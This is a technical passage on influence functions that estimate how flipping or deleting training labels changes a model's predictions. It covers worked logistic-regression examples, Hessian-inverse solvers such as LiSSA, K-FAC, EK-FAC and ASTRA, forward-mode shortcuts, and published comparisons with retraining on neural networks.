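A Newton step is still only an approximation unless the loss is quadratic, and a model with a single parameter can show how far off it can be. Suppose a logistic regression has only an intercept, so that it gives every example the same logit, like the spam filter above. If m of its ten training labels are 1, the fitted probability p is m/10 and the logit is log(m/(10 − m)). The Hessian is p(1 − p), so flipping one label changes the logit by an estimated 0.1/(p(1 − p)), up or down.

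| Training labels | Change | First-order estimate | One Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six ones | Flip a one | −0.417 | −0.417 | −0.405 |
| Six ones | Flip a zero | +0.417 | +0.417 | +0.442 |
| Six ones | Delete a one | −0.167 | −0.185 | −0.182 |
| Nine ones | Flip a one | −1.11 | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| Nine ones | Delete a one | −0.111 | −0.123 | −0.118 |
| Nine ones | Flip the only zero | +1.11 | +1.11 | infinite |
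| Nine ones | Delete the only zero | +1.00 | +1.11 | infinite |

The estimate for flipping a one is off by 3% with six ones and by 37% with nine. The curvature of the loss, p(1 − p), is greatest at p = 0.5. If a flip moves the probability towards 0.5, the curvature increases along the way, so the minimum moves less than estimated. The minimum moves more than estimated if the flip moves the probability away from 0.5, because the loss becomes flatter.

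Flipping the only zero is the extreme case. All ten labels are then 1, so the loss keeps falling as the logit grows and has no minimum at any finite logit. The estimate of +1.11 gives no sign of this, because flipping a one in the same dataset gives an estimate of exactly the same size. Adding a penalty makes the true change finite but doesn't make the estimate accurate. With an L2 penalty of λ = 0.01, the estimate for this flip is +0.87 and the true change is +1.37.

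More data helps only if it includes more of the rarer label. With 900 ones and 100 zeros, the estimate for flipping a one is within half a percent of the truth. With 999 ones and a single zero, the estimate for flipping the zero is still about +1, but the true effect is infinite. Leverage can't be used to detect this error, because every example in that dataset has a leverage of 1/1000. Large datasets contain many small estimation problems of this kind. For example, in a spam filter with one weight per word, the weight of a word that occurs in only ten emails depends mostly on those ten labels.

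Breheny warns in lecture notes on regression that one-step approximations are usually good but can be far off when a single point has a very large influence. In logistic regression, moving a logit by t changes its p(1 − p) by a factor of at most eᵗ. So if the estimated step moves no training example's logit by more than 0.1, the curvature changes by at most about 10% along the way, and one Newton step should be a close approximation. In the ten-label model, flipping the only zero gives a step of 1.11, along which the curvature falls from 0.09 to 0.034.

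Rubinstein and Hopkins's second paper supports checking the loss locally in this way. Earlier proofs assumed that the loss curves strongly everywhere. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove that, for deletion, there is a minimum nearby if the loss curves strongly near the Newton step and its Hessian doesn't change too fast along that step.

A second Newton step is another way to test the estimate, and it takes little compute in a small model. If one of nine 1s is flipped to 0, the second step changes the estimate from −1.11 to −0.83, close to the true −0.81. If the only 0 is flipped to 1, the second step adds another +1.04 to the first step's +1.11, which suggests that the parameters aren't converging.

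### Flipping several labels at once

In linear regression, single-label estimates add up exactly because the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. In logistic regression, the sum of the relabelling influences is one Newton step for the whole group, since the changes in the gradient add up and the Hessian contains no labels. But this step is longer than the step for a single flip, so the curvature can change more along it. After the first flip, every training example has a new p(1 − p), so the second flip acts on a different model from the one used to estimate its effect.

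The ten-label model shows how quickly this matters.

| Ones flipped to zero | Sum of estimates, from six ones | Retraining | Sum of estimates, from nine ones | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.42 | −0.41 | −1.11 | −0.81 |
| 2 | −0.83 | −0.81 | −2.22 | −1.35 |
| 3 | −1.25 | −1.25 | −3.33 | −1.79 |
| 4 | −1.67 | −1.79 | −4.44 | −2.20 |
| 5 | −2.08 | −2.60 | −5.56 | −2.60 |

Starting from nine ones, the estimate is −1.11 for every flip, but the first four flips actually contribute −0.81, −0.54, −0.44 and −0.41. Starting from six ones, the summed estimate is almost exact after three flips, because the curvature rises and then falls along the way and the errors cancel. After five flips, it is 20% too small. The error depends on how far the model moves and in which direction, not on the number of labels flipped. Flipping a one and a zero together leaves the model unchanged, and the two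 estimates correctly add up to zero.

Carey, Van and Wu (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Utility Loss*, tested summed label changes using randomised response, a privacy technique that keeps each label with a set probability and otherwise replaces it with another class. They estimated how randomising a group's labels would change a logistic regression's test loss, then randomised the labels and retrained the model to check. On Adult, a collection of census records, the groups ranged from 1% to 30% of the people of one gender. The estimate's average error grew from 0.0005 for the smallest group to 0.0292 for the largest, a 58-fold increase for a group 30 times larger. On a version of MNIST with four digit classes, the error grew from 0.0009 to 0.0283.

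The rank correlation between estimated and actual changes on Adult rose at the same time, from 0.42 to 0.99, but this is weak evidence that the method works for large groups. Carey and colleagues calculated each correlation across 30 privacy settings for a group of fixed size. Their estimate for a group is a fixed number multiplied by the probability of a label change, so a high correlation shows only that noisier labels did more damage, not that the method can tell one group of labels from another.

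A variant of the experiment supports the idea that the error comes from the model's movement, not from the number of changed labels. Training with a loss that corrects for the known noise, and so has nearly the same minimum as the loss on clean data, reduced the error for the largest Adult group from 0.0292 to 0.0013.

The evidence on groups is broader for deletion. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) tested 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, on each of five datasets. Many groups were chosen to have similar inputs or similar gradients, so that removing them would change the model a lot. The summed estimates ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, but they were often far too small. On most of the datasets, one Newton step, which accounts for the change in the Hessian,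 came close to the result of retraining, so nearly all of the error came from ignoring that change. The paper also constructs artificial data in which a group's influence and its Newton step have opposite signs, so good rankings aren't guaranteed.

In logistic regression, summed relabelling influence has no such gap because it already is the Newton step. This suggests it should be more accurate than deletion influence for groups that move the model equally far. However, a flip usually moves the model farther than a deletion does. If an example has a residual of 0.1, flipping its label changes the gradient ten times as much as deleting the example.

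The error also depends on how the group of examples was chosen. In the logistic setting of Rubinstein and Hopkins, the Newton step's error for deleting k random examples grows like kd/n². For the worst possible group of k examples, it grows like (k² + kd)/n², so once k is well above d, doubling the group quadruples the error. The effects of random examples partly cancel because they move the model in different directions. A search for labels that would reverse a prediction selects examples that move the model in the same direction, as the worst groups do. This is a likely reason why retraining confirmed only 51% to 87% of the sets that Yang and colleagues found.

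*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) accounts for some of the interaction within a group by adding a term to deletion influence that multiplies the curvature of each example in the group by the gradient of every other example. For logistic regression on MNIST with half of the training examples removed, the term improved the correlation between the estimates and retraining by more than 55%. It made little difference for small random groups, but for groups from a single class the gain was at least 15% at every group size.

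Their correction does nothing for relabelling in logistic regression. It accounts for the curvature that leaves with the deleted examples, and a flip removes none. The remaining second-order error comes from the third derivative of the loss, which Basu and colleagues assume to be small and leave out. Carrying the expansion of the zero-gradient condition one order further gives the missing term for relabelling. If Δ is the summed first-order change in the parameters, the corrected change is

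Δ − ½·H⁻¹·(1/n)·Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i)(1 − 2p_i)(x_iᵀΔ)²x_i.

The sum runs over all training examples, so the correction takes one pass through the data and one more multiplication by H⁻¹. In the ten-label model it is −½(1 − 2p)Δ². When one of six ones is flipped, it changes the estimate from −0.417 to −0.399, and the true change is −0.405. For one of nine ones, it improves the estimate from −1.11 to −0.62, and the true change is −0.81. For four of nine ones, it changes the estimate from −4.44 to +3.46, although the true change is −2.20. The correction grows with the square of the step, so it can improve an estimate that was already reasonable but makes poor ones worse. When flipping a group of labels moves the model as far as in this last case, retraining once with all the new labels is safer.

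## How is it computed for models with many parameters?

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries. Koh and Liang's digit classifier has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries and fits easily in memory. The Hessian of a network with a billion parameters would take up 4 exabytes at the usual four bytes per entry. With n training examples, building the Hessian takes on the order of np² operations and inverting it takes on the order of p³. For a billion parameters, p³ is 10²⁷, so a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 30,000 years to do the inversion.

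### One solve per test example

The estimate doesn't need H⁻¹ itself, only its product with a vector. Because H is symmetric, the multiplication can start from the test example:

s = H⁻¹∇f(x_t), and then ∂f(x_t)/∂y = −(1/n)·sᵀ∇y∇θℓ(x, y; θ̂).

(In this section, s is always this vector, not a logit.) It depends on the test example but not on the training example, so the slow computation is done only once per test example, and each training label then needs only one quick product. Starting from the training examples instead would require a separate solve for each of the 55,000 digits. If the training objective included a small reward for a higher value of f(x_t), the trained parameters would start to move in the direction s.

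We can find s without building H by using Hessian-vector products. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient of the training loss changes as the parameters move along v. Koh and Liang note that for a single example, automatic differentiation computes this product in about the same time as a gradient, so one product over the whole training set requires on the order of np operations.

### Conjugate gradients and the series estimator

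The vector s minimises the quadratic ½tᵀHt − tᵀ∇f(x_t), so an optimisation method can find it. Conjugate gradients, the standard choice, reaches s in at most p steps, apart from rounding errors, and usually gets close in far fewer. The only approximation comes from stopping early. *Influence functions for data mislabeling*, a tutorial for the Python library pyDVL, compares this method with inverting H explicitly on a small logistic regression. The average influence of ten flipped labels was −0.8448 with conjugate gradients and −0.8450 with inversion.

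However, every conjugate gradient step goes through all n training examples. *Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) splits each pass into small batches to handle more than a million examples. This keeps memory use constant, but the time still grows with n. Estimating H from a different random batch at each step would be faster, but conjugate gradients works poorly with the resulting noise, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues point out in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025).

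Koh and Liang's other method works with random batches. For a number h between 0 and 1, 1/h equals 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)² + …, and the same series gives the inverse of a matrix whose eigenvalues, the curvatures along its principal directions, lie in that range. With v = ∇f(x_t), the recursion is

r₀ = v, r_j = v + (I − H_j)r_{j−1},

where H_j is the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example. H_j equals H on average, so r_j approaches s on average. If some curvatures exceed 1, multiplying H_j by a small number α, and the final result by α too, fixes the problem. Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, which is 50,000 products in all, fewer than one pass through the data. The method is usually called LiSSA, after the optimisation algorithm it comes from.

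Stopping the series early underestimates the result along directions where the loss is nearly flat. Along a direction with curvature h, J terms recover a fraction 1 − (1 − αh)ᴶ of the correct value. With α = 1 and 5,000 terms, that is 99% for h = 0.001 but only 39% for h = 0.0001. Wang and colleagues show that stopping after J terms has roughly the same effect as extra damping of 1/(αJ). Damping replaces H with H + λI, so the solver divides by h + λ instead of h. This shrinks the result most along nearly flat directions, where a changed label can move the parameters farthest, and has little effect where the loss curves sharply. When Wang and colleagues removed the low-curvature directions from s for two small image classifiers, the estimates predicted the results of retraining much less well.

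### The Gauss–Newton matrix

A neural network's Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, in which case the series diverges and conjugate gradients can break down. Most current methods therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton matrix G. For softmax cross-entropy, the exact Hessian is the sum of two parts:

H = (1/n)·Σ_i J_iᵀA_iJ_i + (1/n)·Σ_i Σ_k (p_ik − y_ik)·∇²(logit k of example i).

J_i contains the derivatives of example i's logits with respect to the parameters, and A_i contains the second derivatives of its loss with respect to the logits. G is the first sum and has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible. The second sum, which G leaves out, is small if the network fits its training labels closely. Wrong labels that the network hasn't fitted have large residuals, so the approximation may be worse on noisy data.

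Changing a label doesn't change G at θ̂, because A_i depends on the predicted probabilities but not on the labels. The labels enter H only through the part that G leaves out. Using G amounts to replacing the network with its linear approximation around θ̂. For that linear model, relabelling influence is exactly one Newton step, as in logistic regression.

### Kronecker factors

G still has p² entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) first drops the entries that connect different layers, which leaves one block per layer. In a layer with weight matrix W, an example's gradient is the outer product of two vectors, the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output. K-FAC treats a and g as statistically independent, so the block becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, A (the average of aaᵀ) and B (the average of ggᵀ). To apply the inverse to a vector, K-FAC arranges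 the layer's part of the vector as a matrix V with the same shape as W and computes B⁻¹VA⁻¹. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two matrices with a million entries each replace one with a trillion.

EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps K-FAC's principal directions but measures the curvature along each of them separately. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) tested how much each simplification reduces accuracy, using 1,617 images of digits and a network with eight layers of 16 units, small enough for exact calculation. They measured how far each approximate inverse was from undoing the true Hessian, and how well the resulting deletion estimates ranked the outcomes of retraining on random halves of the data. The table shows how much each of the four steps contributes to the total loss of accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC.

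| Simplification | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | Share of lost accuracy, 10 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to one block per layer | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Using G barely reduces the estimate's accuracy once the network has converged, but reduces it a lot before then. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), ignoring the connections between layers causes only 8% of the matrix error but nearly half of the lost accuracy, so a small matrix error doesn't guarantee a good estimate.

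Zhu and Cangelosi conclude in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) that EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models. However, their derivation assumes that EK-FAC has the same principal directions as the true matrix, and Hong and colleagues found that these directions differ more in deeper networks. Researchers still use EK-FAC for language models because it takes little compute. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits a separate block for each of the feed-forward layers it tracks, so its estimates treat all other parameters as fixed.

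### Combining EK-FAC with the series

EK-FAC doesn't become more accurate with more computation, while the series estimator converges to the right answer but can take thousands of steps. Wang and colleagues combined them in a solver called ASTRA, which multiplies each correction in the series by EK-FAC's inverse so that steep and flat directions converge at similar speeds. The first full step from zero gives the EK-FAC answer, and further steps reduce its error.

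ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps. It was easier to tune, since a step size of 0.01 worked in all four plotted settings, while the best step size for the plain series ranged from 0.01 to 1. The improvement over EK-FAC was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, because EK-FAC makes additional assumptions about convolutions. The rank correlation with retraining was 0.25 for EK-FAC and 0.6 for ASTRA with estimates averaged over several trained networks. ASTRA still uses G instead of H and still needs damping.

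### Random projection

Explaining thousands of predictions requires another pass through the training data for each new s. Projection methods do most of the computation once, in advance. They multiply every training gradient by a random matrix that compresses it to D numbers, store the results, and invert a D-by-D curvature matrix. A larger D gives better estimates because compression discards less of each gradient, but the space needed grows with nD for the stored gradients and with D² for the matrix.

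*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reduces both requirements. It stores each compressed gradient as a product of two thin matrices and keeps only the r most important directions of the curvature matrix, using the damping λ alone as the curvature in every other direction. With 233,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, LoRIF took 7 seconds, while an earlier projection method took 211 seconds, 96% of it spent loading gradients. The paper also applies LoRIF to a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids the preparatory passes through the data by recording gradients while the model trains.

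These stores suit deletion better than relabelling. A stored gradient depends on the residuals for the example's original label. With two classes, dividing by the residual recovers the gradient of the logit, unless the residual is close to zero. With ten classes, the stored gradient combines ten logit gradients that can't be separated afterwards, so a store for relabelling would need nine vectors per example.

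LoRIF's curvature matrix causes another problem for labels. Li, Le and colleagues build it by multiplying the loss gradients by themselves and call it a Gauss–Newton matrix, but the loss gradients contain the residuals. In logistic regression, G gives an example's input the weight p(1 − p), while the product of gradients gives it (p − y)². If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the example is wrongly labeled 0, the weight is 0.98 instead of 0.0099, so the example contributes 99 times as much curvature as it should. This lowers the estimated influence of the wrong labels that someone looking for mistakes wants to find.

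### One forward pass for every class

Once s is known, cross-entropy allows a shortcut that works for labels but not for changed inputs. The mixed second derivative of cross-entropy for label entry k is −∇log p_k, and multiplying it by s gives

sᵀ∇y_k∇θℓ = −sᵀ∇log p_k = −d_k,

where d_k is the rate at which log p_k changes as the parameters move from θ̂ along s. The relabelling influence of a change from class a to class b is therefore

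Δf(x_t) ≈ (1/n)·(d_b − d_a).

Moving the parameters along s raises f(x_t). If the same movement makes class b more likely relative to class a on the training example, then changing that example's label from a to b also raises f(x_t).

We can check this method on the earlier spam filter, which has ten identical inputs and a spam probability of 0.2. For the test logit, s is 1/0.16 = 6.25. The derivative of log p with respect to the logit is 0.8 for "spam" and −0.2 for "not spam", so the two values of d are 5 and −1.25. Their difference divided by 10 is 0.625, the same estimate as before.

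Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes all the d_k together. It runs the network as usual and also computes each intermediate value's rate of change along s. For example, if two numbers u and w change at rates u′ and w′, their product changes at the rate u′w + uw′. The run produces every log-probability and every d_k, with no error apart from rounding. According to *Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022), forward mode typically takes one to three times as much computation as running the function alone, while reverse mode, which computes gradients, takes five to ten times as much. Both figures depend heavily on the program. Forward mode also uses little memory, because it doesn't have to keep anything for a backward pass. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) puts its memory use at twice that of the function itself.

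On the MNIST data, 55,000 forward-mode passes thus score all 495,000 possible changes to a single label. Computing a loss gradient for each possible label would take ten backward passes per image. Koh and Liang's procedure for changed inputs differentiates the product of s and the loss gradient a second time. Applied to labels, it would also cover all classes at once, but it needs backward passes through the network. The d_k also cover soft labels, since changing each entry k of the label by δ_k has an estimated effect of (1/n)·Σ_k δ_k·d_k. For squared error, the formula requires only the derivative of the prediction along s, which the same pass gives.

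In pseudocode, with M for EK-FAC's damped inverse:

```
g = gradient of f(x_t) at θ
s = M·g
repeat J times:
    draw a random batch of training examples
    G = Gauss–Newton matrix of the batch    # used only in the product G·s
    s = s − α·M·(G·s + λ·s − g)

for each training example (x, a):
    d = derivatives of all log-probabilities at x along s    # forward mode
    for each class b:
        influence[x, b] = (d[b] − d[a]) / n
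```

Replacing M with the identity matrix and starting from s = 0 gives the plain series. The second loop takes the same amount of work no matter how accurate s is, so on a large training set a few hundred solver steps may add little to the total computation.

### Stepping on the test example

Other methods also run forward passes over the training data, but use a different direction in parameter space. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) take a few gradient steps that raise the loss on the test example, then record how much the loss on each training example changes. They argue that this works because H is symmetric, so a training example's effect on a test example equals, to first order, the test example's effect on the training example. For a vision transformer, they found that computing gradients took up to 10.92 times as long as a forward pass and used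 5.36 times as much memory.

However, the symmetry applies to a model retrained with the test example added, and Ko and colleagues replace retraining with a few steps on the test loss alone. After one step, the change in a training example's loss is approximately the step size times the product of the two gradients, without H⁻¹. Koh and Liang showed what happens when H⁻¹ is left out for their classifier of 1s and 7s. Because pixel values are never negative, every training image with the test image's label seemed helpful and every other image seemed harmful, but many harmful images actually had the same label as the test image.

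*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) takes gradient steps in both directions and ranks training examples by the absolute change in their loss. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, which shows whether changing a label would raise or lower the test quantity.

Both methods measure only the loss under the existing label, but the same forward passes produce the probabilities of all classes, so the methods could also score relabellings without extra passes. Moving the parameters a small distance along s instead of along the test gradient would also restore H⁻¹. The changes in the log-probabilities, divided by the distance, would then approximate the d_k. This is a reasonable substitute where forward mode isn't available, but the distance has to be chosen carefully, because rounding error dominates if it is too small and the network's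 curvature dominates if it is too large.

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) does the heavy computation on the training examples in advance. For each training example, it runs gradient descent with the example weighted slightly up and slightly down, and stores the resulting parameter changes. Each new test example then needs only two forward passes per stored training example. The descent steps add up to the same truncated series as LiSSA, so the method loses the same flat directions. It suits problems with a few data sources and very many test examples. To estimate the effects of label changes, it would need a separate run for each alternative class, and every stored change is as large as the model.

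### What current software offers

pyDVL has a mode called "perturbation", but it differentiates with respect to inputs only. Its output has one number for each combination of test example, training example and input feature, with no entry for the label. torch-influence, a small library for PyTorch, estimates the effect of removing training examples. It can use G instead of H, and its LiSSA solver has settings for the damping, the number of repeats, the number of steps and the scale. dattri lets users choose the solver and write their own target function. For TensorFlow, Influenciae's *Arnoldi Influence Calculator* uses Arnoldi iteration, which approximates H by a small number of its dominant directions and so risks losing the flat ones.

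None of these documented functions returns a derivative with respect to the label, but pyDVL can estimate the effect of a complete relabelling in two scoring calls. According to its documentation, pyDVL fits the Hessian to one set of data and takes the training examples to be scored as a separate argument. A user can therefore fit the Hessian to the original data, score an example with its old label and then with its new one, subtract the first result from the second, and divide by −n. With many classes, the forward-mode shortcut is faster, and it takes only a few lines of code using the jvp function in JAX or PyTorch.

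## Does the estimate hold for neural networks?

The estimate can be wrong for a neural network even with a perfect solver, because the formula assumes a strictly convex loss and training that has reached the minimum, and neither holds for deep networks. The right answer is itself unclear, since training a network twice on the same data can produce two different models. Nearly all the experiments on this question deleted or reweighted training examples instead of changing labels, so applying their results to label changes relies mostly on the mathematics.

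### How deep networks break the assumptions

A large network can usually fit its training data with many different sets of weights, and the set it ends up with depends on where training starts. Retraining can start again from the initial weights (a cold start) or continue from the trained ones (a warm start). With a strictly convex loss, both lead to the same model, but in a network they can lead to very different weights. The formula describes how the model's current minimum would shift, so it matches warm-start retraining more closely.

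This local version doesn't need convexity. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that if the gradient is zero at the trained weights and the Hessian there is invertible, a slightly changed loss also has a point with zero gradient nearby. The inverse Hessian times a mixed second derivative gives the shift between the two points. The theorem covers any smooth change to the loss, including a gradual change of label. It doesn't guarantee that retraining would end at that nearby point.

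Training also tends to stop before the gradient reaches zero, to save computation or avoid overfitting, so further training changes the model even if the data stay the same. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, and then continued for two more epochs on the same data. The loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A single training image would need to have a large effect to be noticeable against a change of that size.

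The Hessian causes two further problems. First, at the trained weights of a deep network, the loss often curves downwards in some directions, and a Newton step in such a direction moves towards a maximum instead of a minimum. Damping corrects this only if λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. In Schioppa and colleagues' image network, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, while the damping was of the order of 0.0001. Second, most eigenvalues are close to zero, and dividing by them magnifies errors. If the curvature is 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the gradient becomes an error of 10 in the parameters. Using the Gauss–Newton matrix instead of the Hessian removes the negative eigenvalues but not the ones near zero.

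Finally, the estimate depends on chance in training. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST in two ways that differed only in the order of two images from the same class. One image had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. A score from one training run therefore may not hold for another, and the list of important labels may also change.

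### What damping does to the answer

Adding λ to every curvature has the same effect as adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the retraining problem, which pulls the new weights towards the old ones. Weight decay, the usual L2 penalty, instead pulls the weights towards zero during training and so changes the trained model.

Damping has the most effect where the loss is nearly flat, and cross-entropy becomes flat once a network has fitted its labels. With two classes, the curvature p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999. With more classes, every entry of the matrix A_i in the Gauss–Newton formula goes to zero as one probability approaches 1. The other part of the Hessian contains the residuals, which also go to zero, so the whole Hessian shrinks while λ stays the same.

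This affects deletion less than relabelling. The gradient of a well-fitted example is small, so the numerator of the deletion estimate shrinks along with the curvature. The gradient difference for a relabelling, −∇(s_b − s_a), contains no residual and doesn't shrink.

For example, suppose a spam filter has a single weight, and its input is +1 for emails that contain the word "prize" and −1 for the rest. In all ten training emails, the word appears exactly when the label is "spam". Without a penalty, the weight keeps growing during training, so the probability p of the correct label depends on when we stop. If we flip one label and train again, nine of the ten labels fit the pattern, and the weight settles at log 9, or about 2.2, where the filter gives each of those nine labels a probability of 0.9. The estimated change in the weight is −0.1/(p(1 − p) + λ), where p is the probability before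 the flip.

| Probability of the correct label when training stops | Estimate without damping | Estimate with λ = 0.001 | Estimate with λ = 0.01 | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −10 | −9.2 | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| 0.999 | −100 | −50 | −9.1 | −4.7 |
| 0.9999 | −1,000 | −91 | −9.9 | −7.0 |

Without damping, the estimate is far too large and gets worse the longer we train. With damping, it approaches −0.1/λ, so in the last row its size depends almost entirely on λ, which the user chose for numerical reasons. The undamped estimate for deleting an email is −0.1/p, which stays close to −0.1 in every row.

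In a network, the curvature also depends on how strongly the logits respond to the weights, so damping takes over in some directions earlier than in others. Once λ exceeds the curvature in all the directions that matter, the inverse is approximately 1/λ times the identity, and the relabelling influence becomes

Δf(x_t) ≈ (1/(nλ))·∇f(x_t)ᵀ∇(s_b − s_a).

The ranking of labels then depends only on how similar the gradients are, and λ sets the scale. Weight decay and soft labels reduce the problem because they keep the network's probabilities less extreme. For example, if the labels are 0.95 and 0.05, a network that fits them exactly still has a curvature of 0.0475 in each logit.

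### Comparisons with retraining

In the first check on a neural network, the estimated and actual changes in test loss had a correlation of 0.86. Koh and Liang ran this check in 2017 on a 2,616-parameter convolutional network, which they trained for 500,000 iterations. They added damping of 0.01 and picked the 100 training images with the largest estimated influence on a test image. They then removed each image in turn and continued training from the existing weights for 30,000 steps. The test was favourable because it used this warm start and included only images with large estimated effects.

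Basu and colleagues found that agreement depends heavily on those choices. On a similar small network for MNIST, agreement was good for the 100 most influential training images but much poorer for images at the 30th percentile of influence. Even among the most influential images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. They then tried larger networks, using the 40 most influential training images and the test image with the highest loss. On MNIST with weight decay, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the small network, 0.51 for LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried.

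They also used Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. An approximate solver can't explain this difference, because none was used. Weight decay didn't always help, though. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

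Basu and colleagues concluded that influence functions are fragile in deep learning, and that they get worse as networks get wider and deeper. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the apparent fragility to the validation procedure. In one example, two sets of estimates both had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with retraining, but only one matched the actual changes in loss. On MNIST, the test loss fluctuated during retraining, which suggested that the network was leaving its original minimum.

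This criticism of the measurements is convincing, but the Iris result is weaker than it looks because Epifano and colleagues retrained only the last layer. Fitting the last layer on fixed features is a convex problem however deep the network is. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, correlation again fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. The poor agreement therefore persisted, and its explanation remained open.

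Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, had already split the discrepancy into five parts to explain it. Three come from the cold start, the damping and the unfinished training. The other two are the errors of the first-order approximation and the solver. In every network they tried, from small regressors to a two-layer language model, the first three were larger than the last two. In logistic regression with an L2 penalty, all five were small.

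They also deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimates with three outcomes. The cold start used the same initial weights as the original run, so a different starting point can't explain the poor results in the first column. The last column uses the proximal Bregman response function, a modified training problem that they devised.

| Network (MNIST) | Correlation with a cold start | Correlation with a warm start | Correlation with the proximal response |
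|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice. Better solvers, such as ASTRA, and averaging over several networks have improved predictions for groups of examples, but predicting the effect of a single example is much harder because that effect is so small.

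In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran a less demanding test, which checks whether influential sentences are relevant, not whether the estimated effects have the right size. They trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical construction or fact, and trained again. For test sentences that only the full model got right, they checked whether the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the removed construction or fact. With the largest of these models, the share was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Plain gradient similarity, the kind of score that heavy damping produces, was consistently the weakest of the three methods they compared. They trained each model with only one random seed.

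### Influence as a proximal response

Bae and colleagues drew a more optimistic conclusion from their table: the estimate answers a different question accurately. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes the general lesson as separating the target from the approximation used to estimate it. Bae and colleagues' target starts from the trained weights θˢ, whether or not they are a minimum, and replaces the training loss with a measure D_i of how far each prediction has moved. For a change of label, their construction becomes

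minimise (1/n)·Σ_i D_i(θ) + (1/n)·[ℓ(x, y+δ; θ) − ℓ(x, y; θ)] + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

D_i is a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For cross-entropy, minimising it is equivalent to training on the network's own predictions as soft labels. θˢ is therefore already optimal before any label changes, so unfinished training no longer matters. The last term is the pull from damping. With the Gauss–Newton matrix in place of H, the influence formula is the exact derivative of this response. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted this interpretation for large language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) likewise treats the damped formula as exact influence on a different object.

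For a relabelling from a to b under cross-entropy, the bracket equals −(s_b − s_a). The proximal response is then the network we get by raising the logit of b relative to a on one training example, while keeping the weights and all the training predictions close to their current values. This is a reasonable description of what a particular network learns from a label. It also resembles correcting a deployed model with as few side effects as possible.

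The high correlations in the table may not carry over to label changes. They come from deletions, and deleting a well-fitted example barely changes the network, so the error in a first-order approximation is small. In the one-word filter with p = 0.999 and λ = 0.01, the formula and the proximal response both give a weight change of about −0.009 for deleting an email. For flipping its label, the formula gives −9.1 and the proximal response is −4.1. Bae and colleagues saw the same kind of error grow sharply as they removed more examples at once.

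*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) judges its estimates against the proximal response instead of retraining, which makes sense for someone developing a better solver. But the proximal response may not be the target people want. Someone who plans to correct a label and retrain from scratch needs to know what retraining will do, and for the multilayer perceptron the correlation with that outcome was negative.

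### Influence over a limited number of steps

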